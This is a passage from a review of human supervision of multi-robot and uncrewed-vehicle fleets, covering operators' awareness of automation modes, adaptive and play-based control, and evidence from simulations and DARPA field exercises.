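Miller compared the simple tally with one that gave more weight to important tasks. In the weighted version, responding to a red aircraft symbol that appeared on the map counted for five points, and a photograph counted for one. The tally started at 4 and the level changed at 0 or 8, so a single response to a red aircraft could change the level. Thirty-two volunteers each used one of the two versions for three 15-minute trials.

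| Average | Simple tally | Weighted tally |
|---|---|---|
| Level changes per trial | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds at the low level | 578 | 687 |
| Seconds at the high level | 163 | 70 |
| Photographs answered correctly | 67.5% | 69.2% |

Only the difference in the number of changes was statistically significant. At the weighted rate, one task changed level about as often as all five vehicles in the valley combined, at the rate assumed earlier (7.5 mode changes in 15 minutes). Yet people with the weighted tally reported significantly less surprise at the software's actions, and they tended to rate the changes as a better match for their performance.

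A likely reason is that they could see what caused the changes. Operators who spotted a red aircraft took about four seconds on average, well under the expected 6 to 9 seconds, so almost every aircraft they spotted would have lowered the level or kept it low, while a missed one could raise it. Seeing the cause of mode changes may matter more for mode awareness than having few of them. The evidence is only suggestive, because the answers came from a questionnaire and a person can be unsurprised without knowing which level is in force.

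### The changes a busy operator misses

In Miller's version of ALOA, a message below the map notified operators that the level had changed but didn't include the new level. They could find that in a panel beside the map or in the list of waiting photographs. They could also recognise it from the answers available when they opened a photograph.

An operator too busy to open the photographs could easily be wrong about what would happen to them. If the level had risen to high unnoticed, the operator might expect an unopened photograph to expire unanswered, but the software would enter its own answer, which was wrong one time in five. If the level had fallen unnoticed, the operator might count on the software to answer, but the photograph would expire unanswered.

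Increases in the level are probably the easiest changes to miss, because poor performance triggers them and overloaded operators perform poorly. For example, an operator might be overloaded for a fifth of the mission and notice 35% of changes when overloaded and 90% otherwise. These detection rates come from the earlier experiments with icons and a message counter, so the rates for real level changes may differ.

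| What triggers the change | Share of changes that the operator notices |
|---|---|
| The clock | 79% |
| Performance, with increases during overload and decreases at other times | 63% |

If increases and decreases are equally common, as the second row assumes, nearly nine in ten of the changes the operator misses would be increases, which leave the software doing more than the operator realises. This is the main argument against adaptive control. The argument for it is that an overloaded operator may have no time to ask for help, or may not notice that they need it.

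Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that adaptive systems should, at least at first, leave authority with the operator. The software could ask permission to take over a task (management by consent), or warn that it will do so unless the operator objects (management by exception). Asking permission prevents an unseen change of level, but an overloaded operator who never answers gets no help. With a warning, the operator gets help without having to answer, but may not read the warning and so miss the change. In emergencies, such as when the crew needs protection, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would let the system act without permission.

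### Leaving the choice to the operator

Kidwell and colleagues compared adaptive with adaptable control in an ALOA experiment that Ruff and Calhoun summarise. Each participant completed adaptive trials, in which their performance set the autonomy level for the photograph task, and adaptable trials, in which they could change it at any time through an on-screen window. On average, participants did slightly better on a separate change-detection task when they controlled the level themselves, but they took slightly longer over the photographs.

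Ruff and Calhoun think that delegating work may keep people more involved and alert to unexpected events, but that managing the automation level takes time. Both differences were small, and the detection task did not test whether people noticed changes of level. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence that operators who make their own changes stay more aware of the mission.

The participants' choices also depended on personality. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the highest level, where the software's answer stood unless they vetoed it, and less extraverted people chose the medium level, which required their consent. Operators may therefore set levels partly by temperament, so a colleague who takes over the fleet could inherit settings they would not have chosen.

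Kidwell's participants had only one level to manage. If an operator takes 5 seconds to choose and enter a level, and each setting needs a change every three minutes, one setting would take up about 3% of the operator's time. Five vehicles with three adjustable tasks each have 15 settings, which would take up about 42%. *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003) also argues, without giving figures, that choosing each robot's autonomy level adds a task and lengthens the time the operator neglects the robots.

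An easier way to make changes reduces this burden. Ruff and Calhoun describe an Air Force prototype called FLEX-IT, in which an operator can fly an aircraft by stick and throttle, or speak a command that starts planning for a "play", a named group of automated actions. In an intermediate mode, the operator bends a line extending from the aircraft's symbol on the map, and the aircraft follows it. People usually drew a path in under a minute, and the researchers estimated that this took 90% less attention than flying the same path. Nineteen operators of uncrewed aircraft gave FLEX-IT favourable ratings and comments. These results concern speed and usability, but each way of controlling the aircraft is also another mode that the operator has to learn and keep track of.

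Operators can also decide before a mission when automation should take over. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend software that supports this, as in a US Army system for helicopter pilots called the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. Deciding in advance saves time during the mission, and operators know the rules because they set them. But they still have to notice when a rule's conditions have been met, and they can plan only for situations they foresee.

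An operator can change a mode without understanding what the change will do. Before the Bangalore crash, the pilot selected a lower altitude, which put the autopilot into a mode he did not expect. Adaptable control protects operators best when each command changes only one setting.

### Two ways to manage a team of robots

Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, distinguish two management styles. In the sequencing style, which the fan-out models describe, the operator attends to one robot at a time. In the playbook style, the operator gives a group of robots a plan to carry out together and steps in when it fails. The paper reports four experiments, with 80 people in total, that are relevant to both styles.

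In the first experiment, sixteen people guided a simulated robot through a maze while doing sums. They either steered it continuously or gave it more autonomy by setting waypoints, and it sometimes got stuck. Without an alert, people took significantly longer to detect and deal with a stopped robot when it was following waypoints. The difference disappeared when a beep and a flashing icon signalled the stop. An operator who has chosen a robot's mode may therefore still not notice right away when the robot can no longer continue in it.

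The second experiment resembled the three-robot test described earlier, in which people stationed robots in different parts of the maze. Goodrich and colleagues interpret this as a change of management style, where operators who could not attend to every robot in turn began to manage the team as a whole. A system that can adjust only the LOA of individual vehicles would not support this change.

In the third experiment, 11 people each led three simulated robots that had to tag three opponents. Two robots had to be close to an opponent at the same time to tag it. At random moments the operators had to play Tetris and could not see or control the robots. Goodrich and colleagues compared five arrangements. They used "adjustable" for changes the operator makes.

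| Arrangement | What the operator could order | What the robots did without an order | Contact with opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct steering | Nothing | Lowest |
| 2 | Also Wander and Follow | Freed themselves if stuck while following | Middle |
| 3 | As in 2 | Wandered when idle, followed any opponent they met, freed themselves | Highest |
| 4 | Also a move by the whole team | Followed opponents while wandering, freed themselves, but waited when idle | Middle |
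| 5 | As in 4 | As in 3, including after a team move | Highest |

Few people used the team move in arrangement 4, so it probably scored lower than arrangement 3 because its idle robots waited for orders. Adaptive changes seem to have helped most when the operator was away. During the Tetris interruptions, the robots in arrangement 5 had many more contacts than those in arrangement 3, but arrangement 3 did better while the operator was attending to the robots. The ranking is tentative because the study had 11 people and did not test these comparisons for significance.

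In arrangement 3, the operators also used the automatic changes to find opponents. They tended to wait until a robot began to follow an opponent, then guide another robot to help it. This worked partly because Follow had one simple cause. In the valley, an aircraft in Return could have a low battery or a lost radio link, and the operator could not tell which from the mode alone.

In the fourth experiment, 30 people planned the arrival of three robots at separate targets, either together or in sequence. They used one of four displays, which showed the cost of different arrival times, the robots' paths on a map, the possible arrival times alone, or the costs alone. The map display made the work feel harder and led to plans that exposed the robots to more risk. It was faster only when certain paths were forbidden. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that operators who manage a team may do better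 by adjusting the quality of its plan, such as cost and timing, than by controlling individual robots. On the map, changing one robot's path also changed the others' paths to keep the arrival times in order. After such a change, an operator has to check the whole team to know what each vehicle will do.

### When more than one party can change the mode

If each vehicle chooses its own mode, several vehicles may need the operator's attention at once. Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson illustrate this with two robots that have to pass through a building. The quickest corridor is so narrow that a robot needs the operator to steer it, and the operator can steer only one robot at a time. In a simplified grid version, each robot takes the following number of steps to reach its goal.

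| | Other robot takes the narrow gate | Other robot avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| This robot takes the narrow gate | 16 | 7 |
| This robot avoids it | 19 | 11 |

Each robot does better by taking the narrow gate, whatever the other does. But if both try to take it, each needs 16 steps, compared with 11 if both avoid it. Adaptive vehicles therefore need some way to coordinate their mode changes. Otherwise, each may make a sensible request for help, but their combined requests may overload the operator.

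Mixed-initiative control creates a different conflict, between the operator and the software. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested it with one robot that could drive itself or be steered directly. They compared letting only the operator switch modes with also letting software that monitored performance switch them. When the software could also switch modes, people navigated better, did better on a second task of mentally rotating objects, and had a lower workload. This is the best evidence here for letting both the operator and the software change modes, but it comes from a single simulated robot.

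In an experiment with a real robot, the operator and the software competed for control. Chiou and colleagues had found earlier that operators switch levels of autonomy because performance drops, the situation calls for it, or they prefer a particular level. Software that relies on performance can misread switches made for the other two reasons. Suppose the operator in the valley takes manual control of G1 to look closely at some wheel tracks. The robot stops making progress towards its next point, and software that measures progress may register this as poor performance by the operator and take back control. The researchers gave their software some simplified knowledge of the situation, but they still consider awareness of context a major challenge.

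With one robot, the operator is likely to notice such a reversal soon. With five, the operator could put A2 into Hold and turn to G1, and the software could then put A2 back into Route. The operator remembers giving the order, so has good reason to believe that A2 is still circling. A mixed-initiative system should therefore at least announce every reversal of an operator's order, and perhaps ask before making one.

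### How often should software propose a new plan?

Software that asks before changing a plan avoids such surprises, but each request takes the operator's time. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of prompting in a simulation where different types of vehicle shared out tasks among themselves. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and made the whole system perform worse. Poor performance was associated with disagreement over when to accept the software's prompts to consider a new plan. Operators who ignored the prompts and imposed their own rapid replans increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and performed better.

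Prompts could reduce the number of vehicles an operator can supervise. As a rough calculation, suppose the operator takes 10 seconds to consider each plan and would otherwise have time for 12 of the aircraft described earlier. A prompt every two minutes would leave time for 11 aircraft, and one every 30 seconds would leave time for eight. These figures are not from the experiment, and they assume that the operator accepts each plan without editing it.

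An operator can approve a plan and know the team's goals, yet still be wrong about what a particular vehicle will do. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues) describes a system in which the operator decides which tasks belong in the plan and the software assigns them to vehicles. Vehicles can swap tasks without waiting for the operator, and they decide for themselves when to refuel. The operator also chooses, before the mission, whether each vehicle should circle or search when it has time to spare. In exchange for this uncertainty, the system can respond to changes faster and keep working when the radio link fails. In the experiment, human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, though not on work that needed fast and precise calculation.

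One way to limit the interruptions is to let operators set how often the prompts arrive. Maere, Clare and Cummings (2010) recommend this in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, although they say its full effect on missions needs more research. In a similar study, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) found that most operators changed the rate when they could. The starting rate strongly influenced the rates they chose throughout the mission, so designers still affect operators' workload when they choose the default.

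## Can an intermediary agent spare the operator from tracking each vehicle?

A designer can reduce what an operator has to track by putting software between the operator and the fleet. The operator tells the software what needs doing, and the software chooses the vehicles, sets their modes and adjusts them when something goes wrong. The software may be a single agent that commands every vehicle or a library of plays, each started with one command. Either way, the operator should need to follow a few jobs instead of many modes.

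Researchers have tested both arrangements with people. They reported results on performance, workload and general knowledge of the mission, so any conclusions about awareness of each vehicle's mode are inferences.

### What the operator stops seeing

Suppose the operator in the valley asks an agent to search the northern half. The agent picks A1 and A2, divides the area between them and proposes the plan. The operator approves it, both aircraft go into Search, and the display shows a single entry, "North search: running". The operator turns to the ground robots.

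A few minutes later, A2's battery runs low and it switches to Return. The agent sends A3 to cover A2's part of the valley, and the entry still reads "North search: running". The operator no longer has to fill the gap, but may still believe that A3 is free until they need it elsewhere.

If the operator runs two plays, and each can be proposed, running, in trouble or finished, there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations to track, compared with 2,000 combinations of vehicle modes. But this leaves out which vehicles belong to which play. Each of the five vehicles can be in either play or in neither, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible assignments. Together that makes 16 × 243 = 3,888 combinations, more than the original 2,000, although a few cannot occur (a running play with no vehicles, for example). The operator has less to track only if the agent chooses the vehicles and the operator doesn't need to know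 which ones it chose.

### RoboLeader and the convoy

The US Army Research Laboratory built RoboLeader, an agent that collects information from a group of robots and coordinates them by sending commands and waypoints. Each robot can avoid collisions and find its own way to a point. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, tested how much RoboLeader should do.

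Thirty people from the Orlando area each played the commander of a three-vehicle convoy moving through a simulated town. The vehicles were the commander's own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle about 50 metres ahead and an uncrewed aircraft. Participants had to keep the vehicles set distances apart and change the route when they learned of a threat, a fire or a blocked road. They also had to watch camera views of their surroundings and click on armed civilians and armed vehicles.

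Each participant completed three missions of about 25 to 40 minutes, each at a different level of automation. In the manual mission, participants kept the spacing by pausing and restarting vehicles, and redrew routes by hand. In the semi-autonomous mission, the software kept the spacing. In the "fully autonomous" mission, it also proposed new routes, which the participant could accept, reject or modify, so routes were under management by consent despite the mission's name.

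| Average | Manual | Spacing automated | Spacing automated, routes proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False alarms per mission | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload, rated from 0 to 100 | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

Automating the spacing helped people find more targets. Adding route proposals lowered their reported workload further but did not further improve target detection. The spacing software made each vehicle follow the one in front, and no agent judged what the convoy should do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people benefit when vehicles coordinate routine movements themselves, but weaker evidence for an agent that plans on the operator's behalf.

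The evidence on reported workload is less clear than it looks in the table. Pupils were widest in the manual missions and narrower with each increase in automation, which agrees with the ratings. But blink rate and the number of times the eyes settled on something did not differ between the two automated levels. Wright and colleagues suggest that the lower rating at the highest level may partly reflect boredom.

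The questions about the situation come closer to measuring awareness than most of the evidence so far. Three minutes into each mission, and every four minutes after that, the screen went blank and the participant wrote down an answer. But the score combines all the answers, so it does not show how well people knew what each vehicle was doing.

Average situation awareness did not differ significantly between the three conditions, although Wright and colleagues conclude that RoboLeader improved it. Awareness did improve among people who did poorly on a test of spatial orientation. They answered 57.4% of the questions correctly in the manual missions, against 84.0% for the others, and nearly caught up with them when using RoboLeader. RoboLeader did not improve awareness among people with better spatial orientation. These people detected the most targets when only the spacing was automated, and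 fewer when the software also proposed routes, possibly because they became less engaged.

If that is right, an agent could help weaker operators while making stronger ones less attentive. But each group had only 15 people, and Wright and colleagues compared participants on several traits. A second test of spatial ability, in which people compared rotated cubes, did not show this pattern. The link needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to choose a level of automation for a particular operator.

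### Where the operators looked

An eye tracker recorded where participants looked on the screen. The table gives the share of mission time spent on five parts of it.

| Part of the screen | Manual | Spacing automated | Spacing automated, routes proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 37.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Centre of the forward view from the crewed vehicle | 26.3% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| Uncrewed ground vehicle's camera | 5.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
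| Uncrewed aircraft's camera | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| List of vehicles | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

With automation, people spent about half as much time on the map and more time looking for threats. Wright and colleagues caution that part of the drop in map time may come from removing the spacing task, since people needed the map to judge distances. Even so, operators had fewer chances to see where the vehicles were and what they were doing. Glances at the list of vehicles also fell, from an average of 47 per mission to 18 with automated spacing and 20 with route proposals.

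People's answers to the questions did not get worse, so these eye movements do not show that they lost track of the vehicles. But in a convoy, an operator who knows where one vehicle is knows roughly where the others are, and all three serve the same purpose. An operator whose vehicles are scattered over a valley would miss more by looking at the map half as often.

People also spent only 0.1% to 0.3% of mission time looking at the panel of incoming text messages. When they were busy, they took the information from colour-coded signs on the map instead. Wright and colleagues consider this a successful use of two channels for one message, but note that there were only two kinds of message and that people might misread more varied ones. An agent with more to explain, such as why it replaced one aircraft with another, could not safely rely on a text panel alone.

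### IMPACT: a dozen vehicles and 25 plays

The Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of a control station called IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies). Its operator defends a simulated military base with aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. The vehicles patrol most of the time, but when something happens, such as an unidentified boat appearing, the operator calls a play.

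To watch a building from the air, for example, the operator chooses the "air surveillance" play and the building. One program recommends an aircraft based on arrival time, fuel and weather. Another plans the quickest route that avoids closed airspace. The operator can add details that the software may not have, such as poor visibility, and then confirms the play. A third program monitors the play and alerts the operator to problems, such as an aircraft that will not arrive on time.

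IMPACT also lets the operator work without the agent, by taking manual control of a vehicle or building a play from its parts. The vehicles stay visible on the map, where each play has its own colour, shared by its vehicles and their routes. Patrol routes are white, and routes under manual control are dark grey. Solid lines mark plays in progress, and dashed lines mark plays that the operator is still preparing. Operators can see at a glance which vehicles are working together and which they are steering themselves, but the colour doesn't show what each vehicle is doing within its play.

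An early test was mainly meant to find faults in the design. The operator had six vehicles and 13 plays. Seven people with experience of uncrewed aircraft or base security took part, and six completed the 20-minute mission, calling about five plays each.

A larger test used twelve vehicles (four aircraft, four ground vehicles and four boats), 25 plays and two kinds of patrol. Eight people with relevant military experience trained for a full day. On a second day, each ran four one-hour missions, two with IMPACT and two with a control system without plays. The missions varied in the number and timing of tasks. They did better on several measures of mission performance with IMPACT, needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out a task, and rated it easier to use.

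In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) conclude from their evaluation that the approach supports "effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles". The comparison supports only the narrower claim that eight well-trained people did better with this whole station than with one that lacked plays. IMPACT's operators also had aids besides the plays, and fewer clicks alone could have improved performance, so the gains do not show that people understood the fleet better.

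The number twelve also depends on what the operator had to do. Another person watched the vehicles' camera images and reported what they showed, while the operator decided where vehicles went and what they did. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, cites studies of target tracking in which operators found three or more vehicles difficult to manage, and a simulated reconnaissance mission in which supervising four vehicles exceeded the acceptable workload limit most of the time. These findings need not conflict with IMPACT's, because target tracking requires a person to keep watching the images, a task IMPACT's operator could leave to a colleague.

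The eight operators called 388 plays in their 16 hours with IMPACT, about one every two and a half minutes. They called only three by voice, and those three show how an operator can lose track of a play. A spoken command prepared a play, but the operator still had to confirm it. The two operators who used speech left the window open and called other plays before confirming the spoken one, so a spoken play took 14 minutes on average to complete.

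During that time, the play was still a proposal, so the vehicles had no instruction to carry it out. It is unclear whether the operators forgot to confirm it or thought it was already running because they mistook it for a play that needed no consent. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

IMPACT's operators could also ask the software questions, such as which vehicle could reach the runway area fastest, and get answers in speech and text. They asked most of these questions aloud, even though the software misrecognised nearly a quarter of the words in valid commands. Asking questions helps operators find details hidden by the plays, provided they know there is something to ask about.

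### Tasks on top of plays

IMPACT added a layer above plays, called tasks, because one event can require several plays. For example, an operator might respond to an unidentified boat by sending an aircraft to look at it and a patrol boat to meet it. A window called the Task Manager lists the tasks. The operator then follows tasks, each of which contains plays and the vehicles in them, along with the vehicles' modes.

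*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) reports participants' opinions of a later version, designed for two teammates who each had their own vehicles. Twelve participants worked with another person and twelve with an autonomous teammate. The main window showed an icon for each task, in rows by priority, and the icon's outline showed who was responsible for the task. Participants had to open another window to see a task's steps, which steps were complete, and what message had started the task.

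Participants gave good ratings, averaging 4.38 for the overall look and feel and 4.42 for how clearly they could tell which steps to take, on a scale from 1 to 5. But they wanted the main window to show important details, especially which steps were complete, so they wouldn't have to "drill down" into each task. They also wanted a clearer connection between tasks and plays, and a quicker way to see who was doing what.

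These requests count against the idea that an operator can follow only the top level. People could already reach the information in one click, but they wanted it always in view. A busy operator with ten tasks open would have to choose which ones to check, and would naturally choose those that already seem to be in trouble. A task that looks fine at the top level would get the least attention, much like a vehicle that is performing acceptably in the wrong mode.

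Frost and colleagues redesigned the window to put a bar under each icon, with one section per step that fills in when the step is complete. They also gave all the plays that serve the same task one colour, which makes the connection easy to see. However, colour no longer separates two plays in the same task, so an operator must look for another sign to tell which play a vehicle belongs to. They had not yet tested the new design with operators, and the original ratings measure opinions, not whether people knew the state of their plays.

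### When a vehicle leaves its play

An operator who tracks plays relies on the agent to handle most mode changes alone. How much this reduces the operator's errors depends on what happens to the remaining changes. We estimated earlier that, in the valley, an average of 0.39 vehicles had an unseen change. Suppose an agent fully handles four out of five changes, so the operator never needs to know about them. The table counts only the unseen changes that matter to the operator when there are no alerts.

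| Arrangement | Time between looks at each vehicle | Average number of vehicles with an unseen change that matters |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 100 seconds | 0.39 |
| Agent handles 80% of changes | 100 seconds | 0.08 |
| Agent handles 80% of changes | 10 minutes | 0.47 |

The agent cuts the number by almost four fifths if the operator keeps looking at the vehicles as often as before. But the agent is meant to let the operator look less often, and the eye-tracking data from the convoy suggest that people do. In this model, the two effects cancel out when the operator looks at each vehicle one fifth as often, or once every 500 seconds. An operator who looks less often than that is worse informed about the changes that matter than one with no agent.

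Alerting the operator to each change that the agent cannot compensate for would avoid this problem, as IMPACT does when it warns of late arrivals. The agent must then detect which changes matter. It can detect that an aircraft will be late because it has the planned time, but not that the operator was counting on A3 as a reserve, unless the operator has told it. The agent's reassignments are also automatic mode changes, so the operator may not notice them, just as when software sets the level of automation.

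Sparing the operator from tracking each vehicle is harder when one needs manual control. Suppose a play sends G1 and G2 along two sides of a wood, and G1 slides into a ditch. The operator takes over G1 and needs to know where it is, which way it is facing and what task it was carrying out. Because they were following the play rather than G1, they start with less information than someone who had been checking G1 every minute or two.

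They also need to know what the agent does in the meantime. G2 might stop and wait for G1, continue on its own side, or take over G1's side as well. When the operator lets go of the controls, G1 might rejoin the play, stand still or drive back along its track. Each of these is reasonable, but an operator who expects the wrong one will make a mode error about the agent. For example, they might leave G1 standing beside the ditch, thinking it has rejoined the play. A play therefore needs a clear rule for how a vehicle leaves and returns, and the operator has to learn that rule as well as the vehicle's own modes.

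If an operator steered a vehicle for 161 seconds, the average length of a remote-driving intervention, about one new play would fall due in that time at the rate of IMPACT's twelve-vehicle test. Rebensky and colleagues also cite findings that operators may neglect to monitor agents when their own workload peaks for unrelated reasons, and that workload rises as an agent becomes less reliable, because people take more manual control. Together, these findings suggest that problems across the fleet could draw the operator's attention away from the plays just when more of them are going wrong.

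A designer can limit the problem by making sure very few vehicles need manual control, or by passing those vehicles to a second person, as IMPACT did with the camera images. The operator could then still follow the plays when one vehicle is stuck in a ditch. With two operators, however, each needs to know which vehicles the other has taken. That is why Frost and colleagues' participants all valued being able to see their teammate's tasks, although they disagreed about whether those tasks should always be on the screen.

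## What has happened in field exercises with many vehicles?

IMPACT's dozen vehicles were simulated, but the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes in which one person directed groups of real robots. The teams measured the operator's workload or how quickly the robots got going, and did not ask operators which mode each vehicle was in. Evidence about mode awareness therefore comes from logs and the teams' later accounts, which include one clear case of a supervisor who did not know what a robot was doing.

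### One commander and about a hundred robots

In DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), teams sent swarms of small robots through mock towns that the US military uses for training. Adams, Hamell and Walker, who belonged to one of the teams, report on the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023).

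The swarm consisted of small aircraft and wheeled ground robots, which looked for tags that stood for enemies, bombs and useful information. The commander saw a model of the town in a virtual-reality headset and usually gave orders to groups. An order, called a tactic, might send a group to survey a building. Software picked suitable robots nearby unless the commander named them, so a tactic was much like a play.

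On 16 November, the team put 91 real vehicles in the launch area, 81 of them aircraft. The commander began with a plan of eight tactics, and 74 of the vehicles set out in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles. In total, the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, real and simulated, though not all were active at the same time. The next day, more than 100 simulated vehicles had tasks at once, and the commander's workload stayed mostly normal. The largest group of real vehicles had 140 vehicles and two commanders.

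An operator who attended to the vehicles one by one, as the fan-out models assume, could not have kept up. The aircraft batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes. If each of 91 vehicles needed attention once every 15 minutes, the operator would have had about ten seconds for each.

### How often was the commander overloaded?

The two commanders each wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks used the last 30 seconds of readings to estimate several kinds of workload, and the researchers combined the estimates every five seconds into a score from 0 to 100. They counted a score of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

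Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached the overload threshold. (The published figure of 3.2% is the ratio of overloaded to normal estimates.) If each estimate stands for five seconds, the commanders were overloaded for about half an hour in 17 hours. No estimate fell to the underload threshold. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts and came in bursts. On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and 16.2% of the estimates from that period were overloads, compared with 4.7% for the rest of the shift.

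The 3.1% could be too low. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so the researchers used a constant average for visual workload, taken from a model of a different task. The visual part of the estimate therefore could not rise during a burst of searching the display, although one commander considered visual work the largest part of the load. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values around the average.

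The estimate of physical workload could also be too high, because stress raises heart rate and breathing even when a person is standing still. At 10:43 on 16 November, it was 62.8, though the commander was not moving enough to explain that number. The overall workload from the commander's own ratings at that moment was only 39.

### What the commander could tell about each robot

Each robot appeared in the headset as a simple model, coloured by group. Pointing at one showed its current tactic, its battery level and whether its data were up to date. The display also gave a running count of vehicles by type and marked those that a mock enemy device had "neutralised", which put them out of the mission until somebody revived them.

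Checking the vehicles individually would have taken too long. A commander who did nothing but read the symbols of 74 vehicles, at two seconds each, would need about two and a half minutes per round. If each vehicle changed mode every ten minutes on average, about eight would have an unseen change at any moment, according to the formula used earlier.

The commander was managing groups, so this mattered mainly when a group stopped making progress or its vehicles came back. An aircraft flew home by itself both after finishing its tactic and after being neutralised, so the commander had to find out which had happened before planning the next launch. Several of the overload periods that Adams and colleagues describe in detail involved this kind of question.

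| Time | What the commander was doing | Workload estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, 10:07 | Working out the state of blocked vehicles, and whether returning ones had finished or been neutralised | 70.2, the highest of the exercise |
| 16 November, 10:43 to 10:46 | Working out how many vehicles were still active and how many aircraft needed new batteries | 60 or more for 3 minutes 35 seconds |
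| 17 November, 12:44 to 12:48 | Trying to send orders to simulated vehicles during repeated system faults | 60 or more for 4 minutes 15 seconds, the longest spell |
| 17 November, 13:46 to 13:47 | Checking whether ground robots had their orders and were following them | Some estimates of 60 or more |

The same commander was on duty in all four cases, and stress probably inflated the estimate at 10:43. The table shows that finding out vehicles' states took the commander effort, but not that it was the main cause of overload, because other overloads came while a commander was writing new orders. The number of vehicles was not decisive, since the longest overload came with only 30 simulated vehicles, when nothing was responding properly.

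Even an attentive commander could lack current information, because the robots needed a line of sight to a radio mast and their reports sometimes arrived late. One commander recalled that the display had lagged by half a minute or more while the team kept launching vehicles. On 17 November, the display received no position reports for about four minutes after a launch. Some older aircraft began falling from the sky in high wind, and the commander could not order the rest of that type home until the reports resumed.

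In these cases, the commanders knew that their information was bad and could allow for it, which is safer than holding a false belief. Mixing real and simulated vehicles caused a different problem, because both had the same shape on the display. A commander had to point at a vehicle to see the dashed box that marked it as simulated, and the software that chose vehicles for a tactic would pick either kind. On one shift, a commander had to launch only simulated aircraft, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew outside. The commander picked the vehicles by hand to keep the software from choosing a real one, but named this as one of the situations that felt most overloading.

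On 18 November, the two commanders ran the swarm together, each responsible for half of the team's area. Neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. One said afterwards that it took effort to work out whether they or their colleague had caused something that happened near the boundary. That commander felt a higher workload than usual, while the other felt a lower one. The researchers recorded workload estimates only for the commander who felt the lower workload, and all of them were in the normal range.

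Both commanders had helped to build the system and used the headset for three to eight hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for hazards, revived neutralised aircraft and ran the software that passed on the orders. A colleague also told the commander which plans and tactics to launch. The exercise is good evidence that an expert with this much help can direct a swarm through group orders, but a newcomer working alone might do much worse. The exercise gives no rate of mode errors.

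### One supervisor underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge involved fewer robots but made communication harder. In the 2021 final, in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, each team had an hour to find 40 objects in a course of tunnels, urban structures and caves. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team's supervisor ran four walking robots, a wheeled robot that extended the radio network and, briefly, a small aircraft.

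The supervisor could tell a walking robot to explore within radio range, or to explore beyond it for a set time and then return. They could also send it to the edge of the known map to explore from there, or to a chosen point. The robots also changed mode without an order:

- A robot that lost contact, and had no time allowance for working out of range, retraced its path until the link returned.
- When its allowance ran out, a robot headed back.
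- A robot that had not moved for a set time retraced its path, which the team called recovery.

One screen showed each robot's last reported position and its main mode, such as exploring, returning or waiting for orders. The following figures for the final run come from the team's log. The last four columns are shares of operating time.

| Walking robot | Minutes in the course | Share of that time operating | Exploring | Returning | Moving to a new area | Recovering |
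|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 31.1% | 75.0% | 6.9% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 69.0% | 60.6% | 6.6% | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 47 | 34.1% | 53.4% | 11.9% | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 50 | 57.5% | 81.3% | 12.9% | 0% | 5.8% |

Together, the winning team's robots operated for about 104 of the 214 minutes they spent in the course, or slightly less than half. The rest includes time spent stuck or waiting for orders, so it does not measure the supervisor's attention.

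### A recovery mode that nobody saw

Robot 1 was moving to a new area when an obstacle the organisers had designed to close off part of the course blocked its path. After a while without progress, the robot switched to recovery and tried to retrace its steps, but the obstacle blocked that route too. Only the supervisor could cancel recovery, and the robot was out of radio contact. Tranzatto and colleagues write that the supervisor did not realise the robot was still functioning but stuck, and it stayed there until the run ended.

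Much the same thing happened to robot 4, which met an obstacle while retracing its path. But it was within radio range, so the supervisor cancelled the recovery and sent it to explore elsewhere. This is not a controlled comparison, because the robots were in different places and radio contact affected both what the supervisor knew and what the supervisor could do. Even if the supervisor had guessed robot 1's state correctly, they could not have cancelled its recovery without first extending the network.

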